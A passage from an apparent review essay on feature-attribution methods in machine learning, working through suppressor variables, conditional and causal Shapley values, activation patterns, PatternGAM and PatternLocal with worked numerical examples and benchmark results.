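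Work from 2026 has not settled on either the marginal or the conditional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and recommends marginal values for debugging and conditional ones for predictive importance in the observed data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves out the marginal one, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops statistical inference for the conditional version. *QuadraSHAP* concentrates on the marginal version, averaging over a fixed background dataset. One reason to do so is that conditional removal requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones, which analysts usually have to estimate, and an exact calculation with 20 inputs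 involves about a million subsets.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) brings in causal knowledge by using asymmetric Shapley values, which allow only subsets that fit the causal structure. If X2 causes X1 in the example with f = x1, X2 must join first and its conditional value is ρx2. If X1 causes X2, X2 joins second and its value is zero. The ordinary Shapley value, ρx2/2, is the average of the two. Under marginal removal, the order in which features join does not affect a linear model's scores, so causal knowledge would not change them.

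Both sides of this dispute accept the same numbers for f = x1, but they disagree about whether importance should describe the model's formula or the information an input carries about the model's output. The choice matters less for a suppressor, because it gets credit under both definitions.

### What a suppressor gets

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give a suppressor, using a case simple enough for exact formulas. The target Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the target plus noise, and the second is only noise:

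X1 = Y + H1 and X2 = H2

The two noises are normal, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best possible classifier predicts 1 whenever the following score is positive:

f(x) = α(x1 − (c × s1/s2)x2), where α = 1/√(1 + (c × s1/s2)²)

The factor α scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the score is 0.703x1 − 0.711x2. This classifier is wrong in 3.1% of cases, compared with 13.2% for the best classifier that uses only X1.

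When x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0.5, the second input suggests that about 0.5 of the first is noise, which leaves about 1 for the signal. The score is 0.70, so the classifier predicts 1, which is correct if this estimate of the noise is right.

Several methods use the slope of the output. The gradient is how fast the output changes with each input, which for a linear score is the weight. The suppressor's gradient is therefore slightly larger than that of the informative input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates random variations of a case and fits a linear model to the outputs. Work by Garreau and von Luxburg implies that, for a linear score and normally distributed variations, LIME's weights are approximately proportional to the score's own weights. A partial dependence plot shows the average output at each value of one input while the other input varies over the whole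 dataset. Here the plot for X2 is a line with a slope of −0.711, although Y = 1 is equally common at every value of X2.

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the case in question. Because the gradient of f is constant, an input's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline. The paper's formula with squares does not follow from its own definition. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 0.703 × 1.5 = 1.05 for X1 and −0.711 × 0.5 = −0.36 for X2. The marginal Shapley values are the same because both inputs average zero.

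A counterfactual explanation finds the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision. For this case, the nearest point on the boundary between the two decisions is x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1.00, so the recommended change would be to lower X1 by 0.49 and raise X2 by 0.50. (The paper's printed solution is not on the boundary, but the correct one also changes both inputs.) Raising the recorded value of X2 would make the model treat more of X1 as noise, but would not change Y.

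Permutation importance measures damage to the predictions. Using squared error, Wilming and colleagues obtain

2α + 2α²c²s1² for X1 and 2α²c²s1² for X2

or 1.91 and 0.51 with these numbers. The squared error depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Least-squares weights would give 2.17 and 0.62, so the scale makes little difference here. In terms of accuracy, shuffling X1 raises the error rate from 3.1% to 50%, and shuffling X2 raises it to 19.1%. The second figure is higher than the 13.2% for a classifier that never had X2. A shuffled noise channel no longer matches the noise in X1, so subtracting it adds more noise.

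Conditional shuffling avoids most of this extra damage, but the suppressor still gets a positive importance score. In the heartbeat example, where the best model is X1 − X2, marginal shuffling of the suppressor X2 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 8. If the signal and heartbeat are normally distributed, shuffling X2 only among recordings with the same X1 raises the error to 1.6, and refitting without X2 raises it to 0.8.

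Pixel flipping deletes an input from the trained model. Wilming and colleagues do this by setting the input's weight to zero, and the squared error rises by 1.02 without X1 and by 0.25 without X2. Developers also use pixel flipping to test the "faithfulness" of other explanation methods, on the principle that performance should fall most when the inputs a method ranks highest are deleted. This test favours methods that assign importance to suppressors.

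| Score for the case x1 = 1.5, x2 = 0.5 | Informative input X1 | Suppressor X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, marginal Shapley value | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Change suggested by the counterfactual | −0.49 | +0.50 |
| Permutation importance (all cases) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping (all cases) | 1.02 | 0.25 |

Looking only at the top-ranked inputs would not reliably exclude suppressors. With least-squares weights, permutation importance always ranks X1 first in this two-input problem, because the ratio of X2's score to X1's is the squared correlation between the inputs, which cannot exceed 1. The gradient can rank X2 first, because it depends on the units of the inputs.

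### Why conditional Shapley values are not zero

Conditional removal takes account of how the inputs vary together, and it gives the suppressor X2 no credit when X2 joins first. Knowing x2 changes the expected value of X1 by (c × s1/s2)x2, and the classifier subtracts exactly that amount, so the average output stays at zero. An M-plot, which shows the average output among cases with each value of X2, is therefore flat.

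When X1 is already known, however, X2 does change the expected output. The average output given x1 alone assumes the value of X2 that is typical for that x1, and learning the real x2 corrects the assumption. The formula that Wilming and colleagues derive for the suppressor can be rearranged as

φ2 = ½ × w2 × (x2 − E[X2 | x1])

where w2 is the weight of X2. In words, the suppressor gets half its weight times the difference between its value and the value that X1 would suggest. In the example, x1 = 1.5 suggests an x2 of 0.35. The actual value is 0.5, which gives −0.711 × 0.155/2 = −0.06.

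This result is exact for the linear score. A suppressor's conditional Shapley value averages zero over all cases, but it is generally not zero for individual cases and can be larger than its marginal value. If x2 were 0, its average, the marginal value would be zero, but the conditional value would be 0.12 because a high X1 without the usual accompanying noise is stronger evidence for Y = 1.

The same happens with probabilities in the diabetes example. For the patient with a glucose reading of 140 and a 60 g breakfast, the probability is 15% with nothing known, 15% with only breakfast known, 61% with only glucose known and 94% with both. Adding breakfast first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the probability by 32 percentage points (before rounding), so its conditional Shapley value is 16 points. Glucose gets the remaining 62. With an 85 g breakfast, the value for breakfast is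 −20 points. More generally, any Shapley value will reflect the correction if it includes orderings where a suppressor is added after the input it corrects. The next section explains how the cc-Shapley method of Martin and Haufe uses causal knowledge to prevent this.

One Shapley calculation in the paper does give the suppressor, X2, exactly zero. It divides R² instead of a single prediction, and defines each input's share as its weight times its correlation with the target. X2 has zero correlation with the target, so its share is zero whatever its weight. But this works only if the analyst uses the full model's weights for every subset. If the model is refitted for each subset, R² is 0.56 with X1 alone and 0.78 with both inputs, and the suppressor's Shapley value is half the difference, or 0.11.

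### Benchmarks with suppressors

Formulas for two inputs may not carry over to images or neural networks, so researchers have built datasets in which they know which inputs are informative. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images of two classes by adding together a class signal, a distractor pattern and random noise. They trained linear classifiers on the images and checked whether each method's heat map highlighted only pixels with a marginal association with the class. Most methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, could not distinguish these pixels from suppressors. This result depends on counting any credit for a suppressor as an error.

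*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In one problem the program must tell the shapes apart in fixed positions, and in others the shapes multiply the background, move and rotate, or follow an XOR rule. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the program can use a background pixel next to a shape to estimate the noise within the shape.

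The models' accuracy suggests that they benefited from this. In the linear problem, they classified 88 to 90% of images correctly with independent noise and a signal weight of 0.03. With smoothed noise, they reached almost 100%, even with a lower signal weight of 0.02. The explanations did not improve in the same way. Across 16 methods and three types of model, popular methods often failed to outperform random heat maps or simple edge detectors, which don't use the model. Explanations for the same problem also differed greatly between types of model.

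If correlation causes the trouble, removing it before training might help. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested four whitening transformations and a related technique, partial regression, on smaller images of 8 × 8 pixels, with 10,000 images for each problem. They chose transformations that match each new pixel to one original pixel, so that a heat map still makes sense. The three whitening transformations that treat all pixels together made the explanations nearly as good as they were with independent noise. Cholesky whitening, which works through the pixels row by row and leaves the first unchanged, helped less. So did partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part that cannot be predicted from the other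 pixels. The benefits also varied between explanation methods.

The order was reversed in the two-input problem, where only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. Sphering, one of the three successful transformations, only made it smaller. With c = 0.8 and both noise variances at 1, sphering reduces the suppressor's weight relative to that of X1 from 0.57 (with standardised inputs) to 0.37.

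Whitening gives the suppressor X2 zero importance by moving its use out of the model and into the preparation of the data. Partial regression replaces X1 with X1 − (c × s1/s2)X2, which is already the optimal score apart from its scale, so the classifier no longer needs to subtract the noise. A heat map would place all the importance on X1, but a change in the original measurement of X2 would still change the output. With 64 pixels, each new pixel is a mixture of many old ones, and Clark and colleagues warn that mixing informative and uninformative pixels could even make explanations worse.

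### Correlated maps of the sea

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, studied a different effect of correlation. They simulated maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 grid cells, using the correlations in real ocean data and then strengthening them in steps. The target was a sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so they knew exactly how much each cell contributed. For each of nine levels of correlation and four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the networks' heat maps with the true contributions.

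Average agreement with the truth did not fall as correlation increased, although the researchers had expected it to. With 1,000 training maps it rose at first, perhaps because the prediction task became easier. But agreement became much more variable, especially from the sixth level of correlation onwards. Some heat maps matched the truth closely while others, from networks with similar accuracy, matched it poorly. With a million training maps, nearly all matched well even at the highest correlation. SHAP and a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient gave similar results. LIME had almost no agreement with the truth, and the researchers left it out.

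Krell and colleagues think the variation came mainly from the networks, which had learned different ways to combine similar cells, rather than from the explanation methods. One reason is that tests of how well the heat maps matched each network's behaviour did not get worse as correlation increased. Another is that agreement with the truth rose substantially when they grouped single cells into 2 × 2 blocks, which suggests that the networks differed mostly in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Adding up the SHAP values of single cells gave almost the same results as applying SHAP to whole blocks, so correlation within a block did not seem to distort SHAP itself.

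When different networks produced similar heat maps, the maps also tended to match the truth. An analyst who doesn't know the true answer can therefore train several networks and check whether their explanations agree. But this check would not detect a suppressor. The scores in the two-input problem come from the best possible classifier, so networks trained on more and more data would converge on those scores, and their heat maps would all credit X2. More data helped in the ocean study because every cell contributed to the target, and the networks only had to learn what each one contributed.

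## Methods that give a denoising input no credit

A researcher who wants to locate a signal needs a score that assigns no importance to a pure noise channel, even if the best model relies heavily on that channel. Wilming and colleagues express this requirement as the statistical association property (SAP): a method may assign importance to a feature only if that feature is marginally associated with the target. An analyst can always satisfy the SAP by examining each feature alone, but satisfying it is harder when explaining a model that uses all the features together.

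### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues, in their paper with the EEG examples, distinguish two kinds of model by their aims. One kind is meant to show where a brain function is located, which a surgeon needs to know before removing brain tissue. The other only has to read a patient's brain state accurately, as in a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate.

A backward model goes from the measurements to the signal, by multiplying each channel by a weight and adding the results:

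ŝ = w1X1 + w2X2

A forward model goes from the signal to the measurements, which is the direction in which the data arose:

X1 = a1ŝ + noise and X2 = a2ŝ + noise

The numbers a1 and a2 are the activation pattern, which describes the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each channel. The surgeon needs this pattern rather than the weights the device uses.

Every linear backward model has exactly one matching pattern. For a model with one output, it is

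a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and w is the list of weights. Each entry equals Cov(Xj, ŝ)/Var(ŝ), the slope from a regression of channel j on the model's output.

In the second EEG example, the optimal weights were proportional to (1, 2), although X2 carried no information about the mental state. Over both states together, X1 has variance 3.27, X2 has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Then

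Cov(X1, ŝ) = 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67

Cov(X2, ŝ) = −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0

Var(ŝ) = 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67

and the pattern is (1, 0). The counterpart example had the same weights, but both channels were informative. There the two covariances are both 0.89, the output variance is again 2.67, and the pattern is (⅓, ⅓). The formula separates the two cases because it also uses the covariance of the recordings.

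The errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with every input, since otherwise a different weight would reduce them. Each input therefore has the same covariance with the model's output as with the target. A suppressor such as X2 has zero covariance with the target, so its covariance with the output is also zero.

The pattern adds little in this situation because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, an analyst could get the same numbers, up to a common scale, by computing each channel's covariance with the target without fitting a model. The formula is more useful when there is no measured target, as when a program splits a recording into components. Haufe and colleagues recorded 59 EEG channels for five minutes from a person sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, and extracted five components of the brain's alpha rhythm. Most such rhythms come from a small region, so a single electrical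 source inside the head should reproduce a correct map of the component. The best single source had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with each pattern, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with each weight map.

### What the pattern assumes

The formula applies only to linear models, and if a model has several outputs, none of them can be a combination of the others. It also defines the noise in the forward model as whatever is uncorrelated with the output. The output may still be a poor estimate of the signal, and if noise remains in the output, noise channels will show up in the pattern.

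Suppose a classifier in the second EEG example used only X1, with weights (1, 0). The pattern's entry for X2 would be −0.30/3.27 = −0.09. The correlation between X2 and the output is −0.43, but the entry is small because X2 varies little. X2 therefore gets credit in a model that ignores it, even though it gets none in the model that gives it twice the weight of X1. Haufe and colleagues recommend checking a model's accuracy on new data before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

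Patterns also give credit to inputs that are unnecessary for the prediction. In the drug example, the best prediction used the blood level and ignored the dose, but the dose has a pattern entry of ½ because it varies with the blood level. This is deliberate, since the pattern is meant to show every channel in which the signal appears. A penalty that sets many weights to zero therefore does not produce a pattern with many zeros.

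In the simulation with 64 channels, where logistic regression gave large weights to a corner that contained only the distractor, Haufe and colleagues compared each map with the true signal pattern. The weight maps had a correlation with that pattern of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. After conversion to patterns, all three reached 0.96 or more. A map of each channel's covariance with the target did equally well, but a map of each channel's correlation with the target reached only 0.87, because the distractor's extra variance lowered the correlation, but not the covariance, in a corner where it overlapped with the signal.

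### Curves instead of weights

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the idea to generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM replaces each weight with a curve, called a shape function:

g(E[Y | X]) = f1(X1) + f2(X2) + …

For a yes-or-no target, g usually converts the probability to log-odds. People can plot each curve in a GAM, so they often consider GAMs easy to interpret. But a suppressor's curve is not flat. In the diabetes formula, a simple GAM with log-odds of 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7, the curve for breakfast is a line that slopes down.

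Their method, PatternGAM, starts from the fitted model and evaluates each feature's curve for every case in the data. The direct counterpart of the activation pattern is then

ai = Cov(fi(Xi), g(Ŷ)) / Var(g(Ŷ))

where Ŷ is the model's prediction. Because the curves can have any scale, this number is hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues therefore fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, which predicts the target from fi(Xi) alone. The regression supplies a slope bi and a constant di, and they redraw the curve as bi × fi(Xi) + di. For breakfast, the slope would be zero and the redrawn curve flat.

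PatternGAM can stretch, shrink, flip or flatten a curve, but it cannot change the curve's basic shape. If a feature has a U-shaped marginal association with the target but the model's curve for that feature is a straight line, the curve PatternGAM redraws is still a straight line.

Clark and colleagues used the method to examine a model that predicts whether patients die, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They classified one feature as a classical suppressor and another as a negative suppressor. They labelled a third an "indirect cause" because it was predictive alone but the model did not use it when the other features were present. The first two labels describe associations, but the third makes a causal claim that the data do not establish, since a near-copy of another measurement would also be predictive alone and unnecessary in the full model.

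On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular explanation methods and the usual reading of GAM curves. The scores used a new version of the earth mover's distance, which is the work needed to move the importance in a heat map to where it should be. This version does not penalise a method for missing informative pixels, which is reasonable if the model itself uses only some of them. The result therefore shows mainly that PatternGAM gives less credit to uninformative pixels, not how many informative ones it misses.

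### One case at a time

A neural network has neither weights nor curves that an analyst could convert directly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, convert a local approximation of the network instead. Their method, PatternLocal, explains one prediction in three steps:

1. LIME or a similar method fits a linear model that imitates the network near the case in question.
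2. The analyst runs this linear model on real training cases and gives more weight to cases near the one in question.
3. A regression of each input on the linear model's output gives the local pattern, usually with a ridge or lasso penalty to stabilise it.

The regression uses the linear model's output instead of the true target, because using the true target would explain the task rather than the network.

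The paper illustrates the method with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d. The target is positive if the signals have the same sign, and the inputs are

X1 = s1 + d, X2 = s2 − d and X3 = d

The best classifier uses the sign of (X1 − X3)(X2 + X3). For a case with signals s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the slopes of this product with respect to X1, X2 and X3 are 1, 2 and 1, so a gradient map gives the suppressor X3 as much importance as X1. If the signals and the disturbance all have variance 1, multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives (1, 2, 0), so X3 gets zero importance.

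Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any local weighting that treats all directions equally, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving more weight to nearby cases changes the covariances. If the variables are normal and the weighting is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the pattern is proportional to (7, 11, 2), so X3 gets 29% as much importance as X1. As the weighting narrows, the pattern approaches the original slopes of 1, 2 and 1. The analyst therefore has to choose between describing the immediate neighbourhood of a case and removing the suppressor completely.

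Gjølbye and colleagues ran their main test on 40,000 XAI-TRIS images for each problem, using networks that classified at least 90% of new images correctly. They compared PatternLocal with LIME, integrated gradients, several other explanation methods and two edge detectors. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between its importance map and the true shapes, and the share of importance that fell outside those shapes. PatternLocal was clearly the best method in most of the nonlinear problems. The exception was the problem with moving, rotating shapes on smoothed noise, where PatternLocal still beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. The shapes in XAI-TRIS have sharp outlines, which makes them easy for an edge detector to find.

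For each problem, the researchers tuned every method's settings to match the true heat maps in a validation set as closely as possible. This makes the comparison fair, but real data have no true heat maps to tune with. The results therefore show how well PatternLocal can work with well-tuned settings, and an analyst who has to guess the settings may do worse.

A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. In the examples the paper shows, PatternLocal's most important regions matched the lesions better than LIME's, and the edge detectors failed because the lesions had no clear edges. The researchers also tested the method on EEG recordings of people imagining movements and judged the explanations physiologically plausible, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct heat map for those recordings.

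PatternLocal needs enough training data near each case, and each input has to mean the same thing across cases. Brain scans in a standard position meet the second condition, but holiday photographs don't, because the same pixel may show a face in one picture and the sky in another.

### What examining features separately can miss

Martin and Haufe describe activation patterns, PatternGAM and PatternLocal as essentially ways of fitting each feature to the target separately. This gives suppressors no credit, but it can also deny credit to features that matter only in combination. Each switch of the staircase light has zero covariance with the light, so a linear activation pattern gives both switches zero, even if the model's output matches the light perfectly.

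A GAM with only single-feature curves could not predict the light. GAMs can also include a joint function f12(X1, X2) for a pair of features, and Clark and colleagues provide a way to interpret such pairs. The credit then goes to the pair rather than to either switch, and the analyst must have included the right pair in the model.

PatternLocal is less affected than Martin and Haufe's description suggests. In the example with two signals, neither X1 nor X2 has a marginal association with the target, yet the pattern (1, 2, 0) gives credit to both. When s2 is positive, a higher s1 makes a positive target more likely, and a local approximation captures this. Strictly speaking, PatternLocal therefore violates the SAP when it finds the interaction. It can still miss an interaction where the local slopes are zero, as in this example when both signals are zero.

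### Setting the other features instead of observing them

Martin and Haufe's own method, causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley), keeps the combinations of features but changes how the other features become known. When a feature Xj joins a set S of other features, its ordinary contribution is

E[Y | Xj, S] − E[Y | S]

In cc-Shapley, it is

E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The method averages these contributions over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights. The feature under study is still observed, but the other features, which Martin and Haufe call its context, are set by intervention.

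Setting the context features instead of observing them matters when the context contains a collider such as glucose, which both breakfast and diabetes affect. Observing glucose makes breakfast informative about diabetes, but setting it with a drip does not, because the drip then determines the glucose level. An intervention can remove connections in a causal graph but cannot add them. Martin and Haufe use this to prove that a feature with no open path to the target in the graph gets zero credit in every context.

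The table gives scores in percentage points for the patient with a glucose reading of 140 after a 60 g breakfast and for a staircase light that is on because its two switches are in different positions.

| Score | Breakfast | Glucose | Each switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 16 | 62 | 25 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0 | 62 | 25 |

Both switches keep their credit because no arrows point into them, so setting a switch gives the same information about the light as observing it.

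According to Martin and Haufe, information from the suppressor now counts towards the feature it cleans. Glucose does get 62 points instead of 46 because the average includes the case in which breakfast is already known and the reading is easier to interpret, but the ordinary Shapley value of glucose already included that case. Glucose does not gain the 16 points that breakfast loses, so the scores no longer add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley values generally lack this property and regard the unequal treatment of a feature and its context as necessary.

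Some earlier causal versions of Shapley values set every feature. Under those versions, glucose and breakfast would both get zero credit, because nothing a doctor does to either changes whether the patient already has diabetes. This method instead observes the feature under study, so a symptom can get credit as evidence.

### When the suppressor is only a second recording

The cleaning effect remains in the glucose example because breakfast directly influences glucose. It disappears if the two inputs only share a source of noise. In the heartbeat example, X1 was the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and X2 was the heartbeat alone. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 2, then X1 = 3 and X2 = 2. With normal variables, the best estimate of the signal is 0.6 from X1 alone and exactly 1 from both channels. The ordinary Shapley values are 0.8 for X1 and 0.2 for X2.

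If the value of the second channel, X2, is set by intervention, it stops recording the heart and no longer helps to clean the first channel, X1. The cc-Shapley values are then 0.6 for X1 and 0 for X2, the same as when each channel is examined alone. If X2 had caused the noise in X1, X1 would still score 0.8, although the recordings would look the same. An analyst who assumes the wrong causal graph will therefore get the wrong score for X1, the informative channel.

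Martin and Haufe exclude this situation by assuming that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. They call the related assumption of uncorrelated noise terms "typically an oversimplification". When one sensor can remove noise from another on the same head or instrument, it is usually because they share a disturbance, so the assumption often fails where suppressors are most useful.

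### Tests on simulated and real data

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. For each system, they estimated the weight of X1 when it was the only predictor, when they also observed X2, and when they set X2 by intervention. In systems where X2 acted almost entirely as a collider between X1 and the target, observing X2 usually moved the weight of X1 far from its value as the only predictor, but setting X2 did not change the weight.

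The theory predicts this result if the graph is known. In the simulation, the researchers inferred the graph from the data with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, so the graph doesn't always have to be known in advance. However, the conditions suited the algorithm well, because all relationships were linear, the noise was not normally distributed, there were no hidden variables, and there were 30,000 observations from each system.

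In their second simulation, each patient has a fasting glucose test, a test of average blood sugar, and a body mass index (BMI) measurement. The equations make the risk of diabetes rise with BMI, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. Diabetes and BMI both raise the two sugar measurements. Yet the ordinary Shapley values for BMI tend to be negative for patients with a high BMI, as if it protected them from diabetes.

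Average blood sugar is 5 + 10Y + 0.01 × BMI² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a BMI of 25, the expected value is 11.25 without diabetes and 21.25 with it; at a BMI of 35, it is 17.25 without and 27.25 with. If the measurement is 17, the patient with a BMI of 25 has a 99.6% chance of diabetes, while the patient with a BMI of 35 almost certainly does not have it, because the high BMI already accounts for the high blood sugar, much as breakfast did.

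BMI alone has a positive association with diabetes, but this association gets only a third of the weight in BMI's Shapley value, and the negative contributions from contexts with sugar measurements outweigh it. In cc-Shapley, BMI contributes the same amount in every context, because setting a sugar measurement changes neither BMI nor diabetes. Its score is therefore positive and the same as if BMI were the only feature. Martin and Haufe wrote the equations by hand, so the example shows that the sign can reverse but not how often this happens with real patients.

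For a real case, they used single-cell protein measurements that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. They kept eight proteins whose causal relations they treated as known, sorted each concentration into three levels, and predicted the level of the protein PKA from the other seven. PKC alone had a slight positive association with PKA, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. High levels of P38 also often had negative Shapley values. With cc-Shapley, PKC kept its slight positive association, and the scores were generally closer to those for each protein alone. For Jnk, all the methods gave similar results.

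Both PKC and P38 are connected to PKA through colliders, so collider bias is a plausible explanation for the difference. But the one-at-a-time scores may miss interactions, so agreement with them cannot prove that the new scores are correct. All the Shapley values also come from cells simulated with a fitted causal model, so the results depend on that model as well as on the published graph.

The calculation requires training many models even for a small problem. Each of the seven proteins has 64 possible contexts, and each context requires up to two newly trained models, for a maximum of nearly 900. With 20 features, the maximum would be about 21 million. Martin and Haufe suggest that approximations could reduce the computation but did not test any. They also restrict the method to data in which each variable has a fixed meaning, which rules out most images, because constructing a causal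 graph requires knowing what each input measures.

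## What it means for a model to use a feature

Activation patterns, PatternLocal and cc-Shapley were developed on the view that giving credit to a suppressor is an error. Haufe and colleagues defend this view by arguing that the purposes for which people want explanations only make sense if important features are associated with the target. Other researchers reply that a model that subtracts breakfast's contribution from a glucose reading does use breakfast, and that anyone checking the model needs to know this.

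### Do the purposes of explanation require an association?

Haufe and colleagues call the SAP necessary but not sufficient for checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to change in the world.

Wilming and colleagues give the example of a radiologist checking an AI diagnosis of breast cancer. The radiologist will probably trust the diagnosis if the explanation highlights tissue that looks cancerous to a human expert, and may dismiss the model if the explanation highlights something unrelated to cancer. If the highlighted patch is healthy tissue that the model uses to correct for the scan's exposure, the radiologist might reject a model that works well, or conclude that the healthy patch is a sign of cancer. They argue that the second mistake is natural, because people who hear that a feature is important often assume that it is associated with the target.

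This is a good reason to tell the radiologist what the healthy patch does, but a weaker reason to give it a score of zero. A label such as "used to correct for exposure" would prevent both mistakes without hiding the patch.

In discovery, a suppressor can send researchers in the wrong direction, for example to study whether carbohydrates protect against diabetes. But Haufe and colleagues give the example of discovering that a disease is related to a complex interaction of several unknown genetic factors, which classical statistics might miss. If the genes interacted like the two switches of the staircase light, none of them would have a marginal association with the disease, so a method with the SAP would have to give each of them zero importance.

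*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes using a predictive model to learn about the world from auditing the model itself. In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something in the world. In the paper's example, a line predicts a student's mathematics grade from their Portuguese grade, and its slope of 0.77 describes how strongly the two grades are associated. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights don't stand for anything in particular. Researchers can still use the whole network to estimate how the target varies with the features.

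On this account, breakfast's role in the diabetes model is a legitimate finding because, among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more have diabetes less often. Freiesleben and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, such findings are about associations, not causes. A researcher therefore needs the SAP only when looking for features that are informative on their own.

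The argument about interventions looks the most secure, because changing a suppressor doesn't change the target. But a marginal association doesn't make a feature worth changing either. For example, glucose is associated with diabetes, but lowering it with insulin doesn't cure the disease.

The SAP can also exclude a treatment that works. Haufe and colleagues mention intensive care units, where doctors might use explanations of a mortality model to choose medications. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, so severity and dose have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that, with all variables standardised, a patient's risk rises by 0.8 per unit of severity and falls by 0.4 per unit of the drug. The correlation between dose and risk is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0. The drug helps every patient, but a method with the SAP could not give it any importance. A correlation of exactly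 zero would be a coincidence, but one near zero would be just as hard to notice in a small hospital's records.

### What an auditor needs to know

People who want to explain the model itself start with how its output responds to the breakfast field. Suppose a software fault attaches each breakfast to the wrong patient. The model would still subtract 0.4 times the recorded carbohydrate, but this would now add noise. The chance of ranking a patient with diabetes above one without would fall from 99.8% to 94.9%, below the 97.7% from glucose alone. An auditor who had seen a score of zero for breakfast might never check that field.

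*xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for feature importance, says that loss-based scores measure "predictive importance (or reliance)" and are not equivalent to measures of statistical dependence. On that reading, a positive score for a suppressor is correct.

Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, so they can remove the rest. Breakfast has to be on that list. But they object that a doctor or a regulator can't learn from such a list how the model uses each feature, or why.

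*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) draws a related distinction between explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, and justifications, which give good reasons for it. It argues that developers too often provide justifications because people find them intuitive. This criticism applies to a radiologist who accepts a heat map because it highlights the expected tissue. It applies less well to the SAP, because that depends on associations in the data and not on what experts find plausible.

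Freiesleben and König also argue that explanation methods can't be wrong, because each describes one aspect of a model and leaves out others. That is a fair defence of a gradient as a description of a formula, but it doesn't help a surgeon who has used the gradient to locate a brain function.

### Choosing the question first

Freiesleben and König conclude that researchers should decide on a purpose before they design or judge a method. Their example is an explanation that shows which changes to a person's data would reverse a decision. "Be younger" is useless to someone who wants advice on getting a better decision, but someone who wants to contest the decision as age discrimination needs to know that a different age would have changed it.

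Raskutti and colleagues take the same position, and say that their goal is "not to identify a universally correct definition of feature importance". One of their examples is a dispute in genomics. Researchers reduce the activity of one gene at a time and train a model to predict how the activity of the other genes changes. The treatment causes some general disturbance in the cell whichever gene it targets. A model that has learned only this disturbance can appear accurate without having learned what any particular gene does. Whether the treatment "matters" to the model therefore depends on whether we are asking about the effect of targeting any gene at all or the effect of targeting a particular one.

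Haufe and colleagues also accept some pluralism, writing that no single explanation can meet the needs of a regulator, a physician and a developer. Ewald and colleagues similarly point out that no score can reveal more than one type of association at a time. The remaining disagreement is whether the SAP is necessary for all the purposes Haufe and colleagues list, and the examples of the interacting genes and the helpful drug suggest that it isn't.

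Pluralism leaves a practical difficulty because people often ask whether a model uses a feature without specifying which sense of "use" they mean. A regulator, for example, may want to know whether a model bases its decisions on an applicant's sex.

### A feature in the formula but not in the output

Haufe and colleagues use a very small example to question what "using a feature" means. Let X2 be independent of the target Y, and let

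X1 = Y − X2

The best model has weights of (1, 1), so its output is X1 + X2, which equals the target Y exactly. This output is statistically independent of X2, even though the model's formula contains X2.

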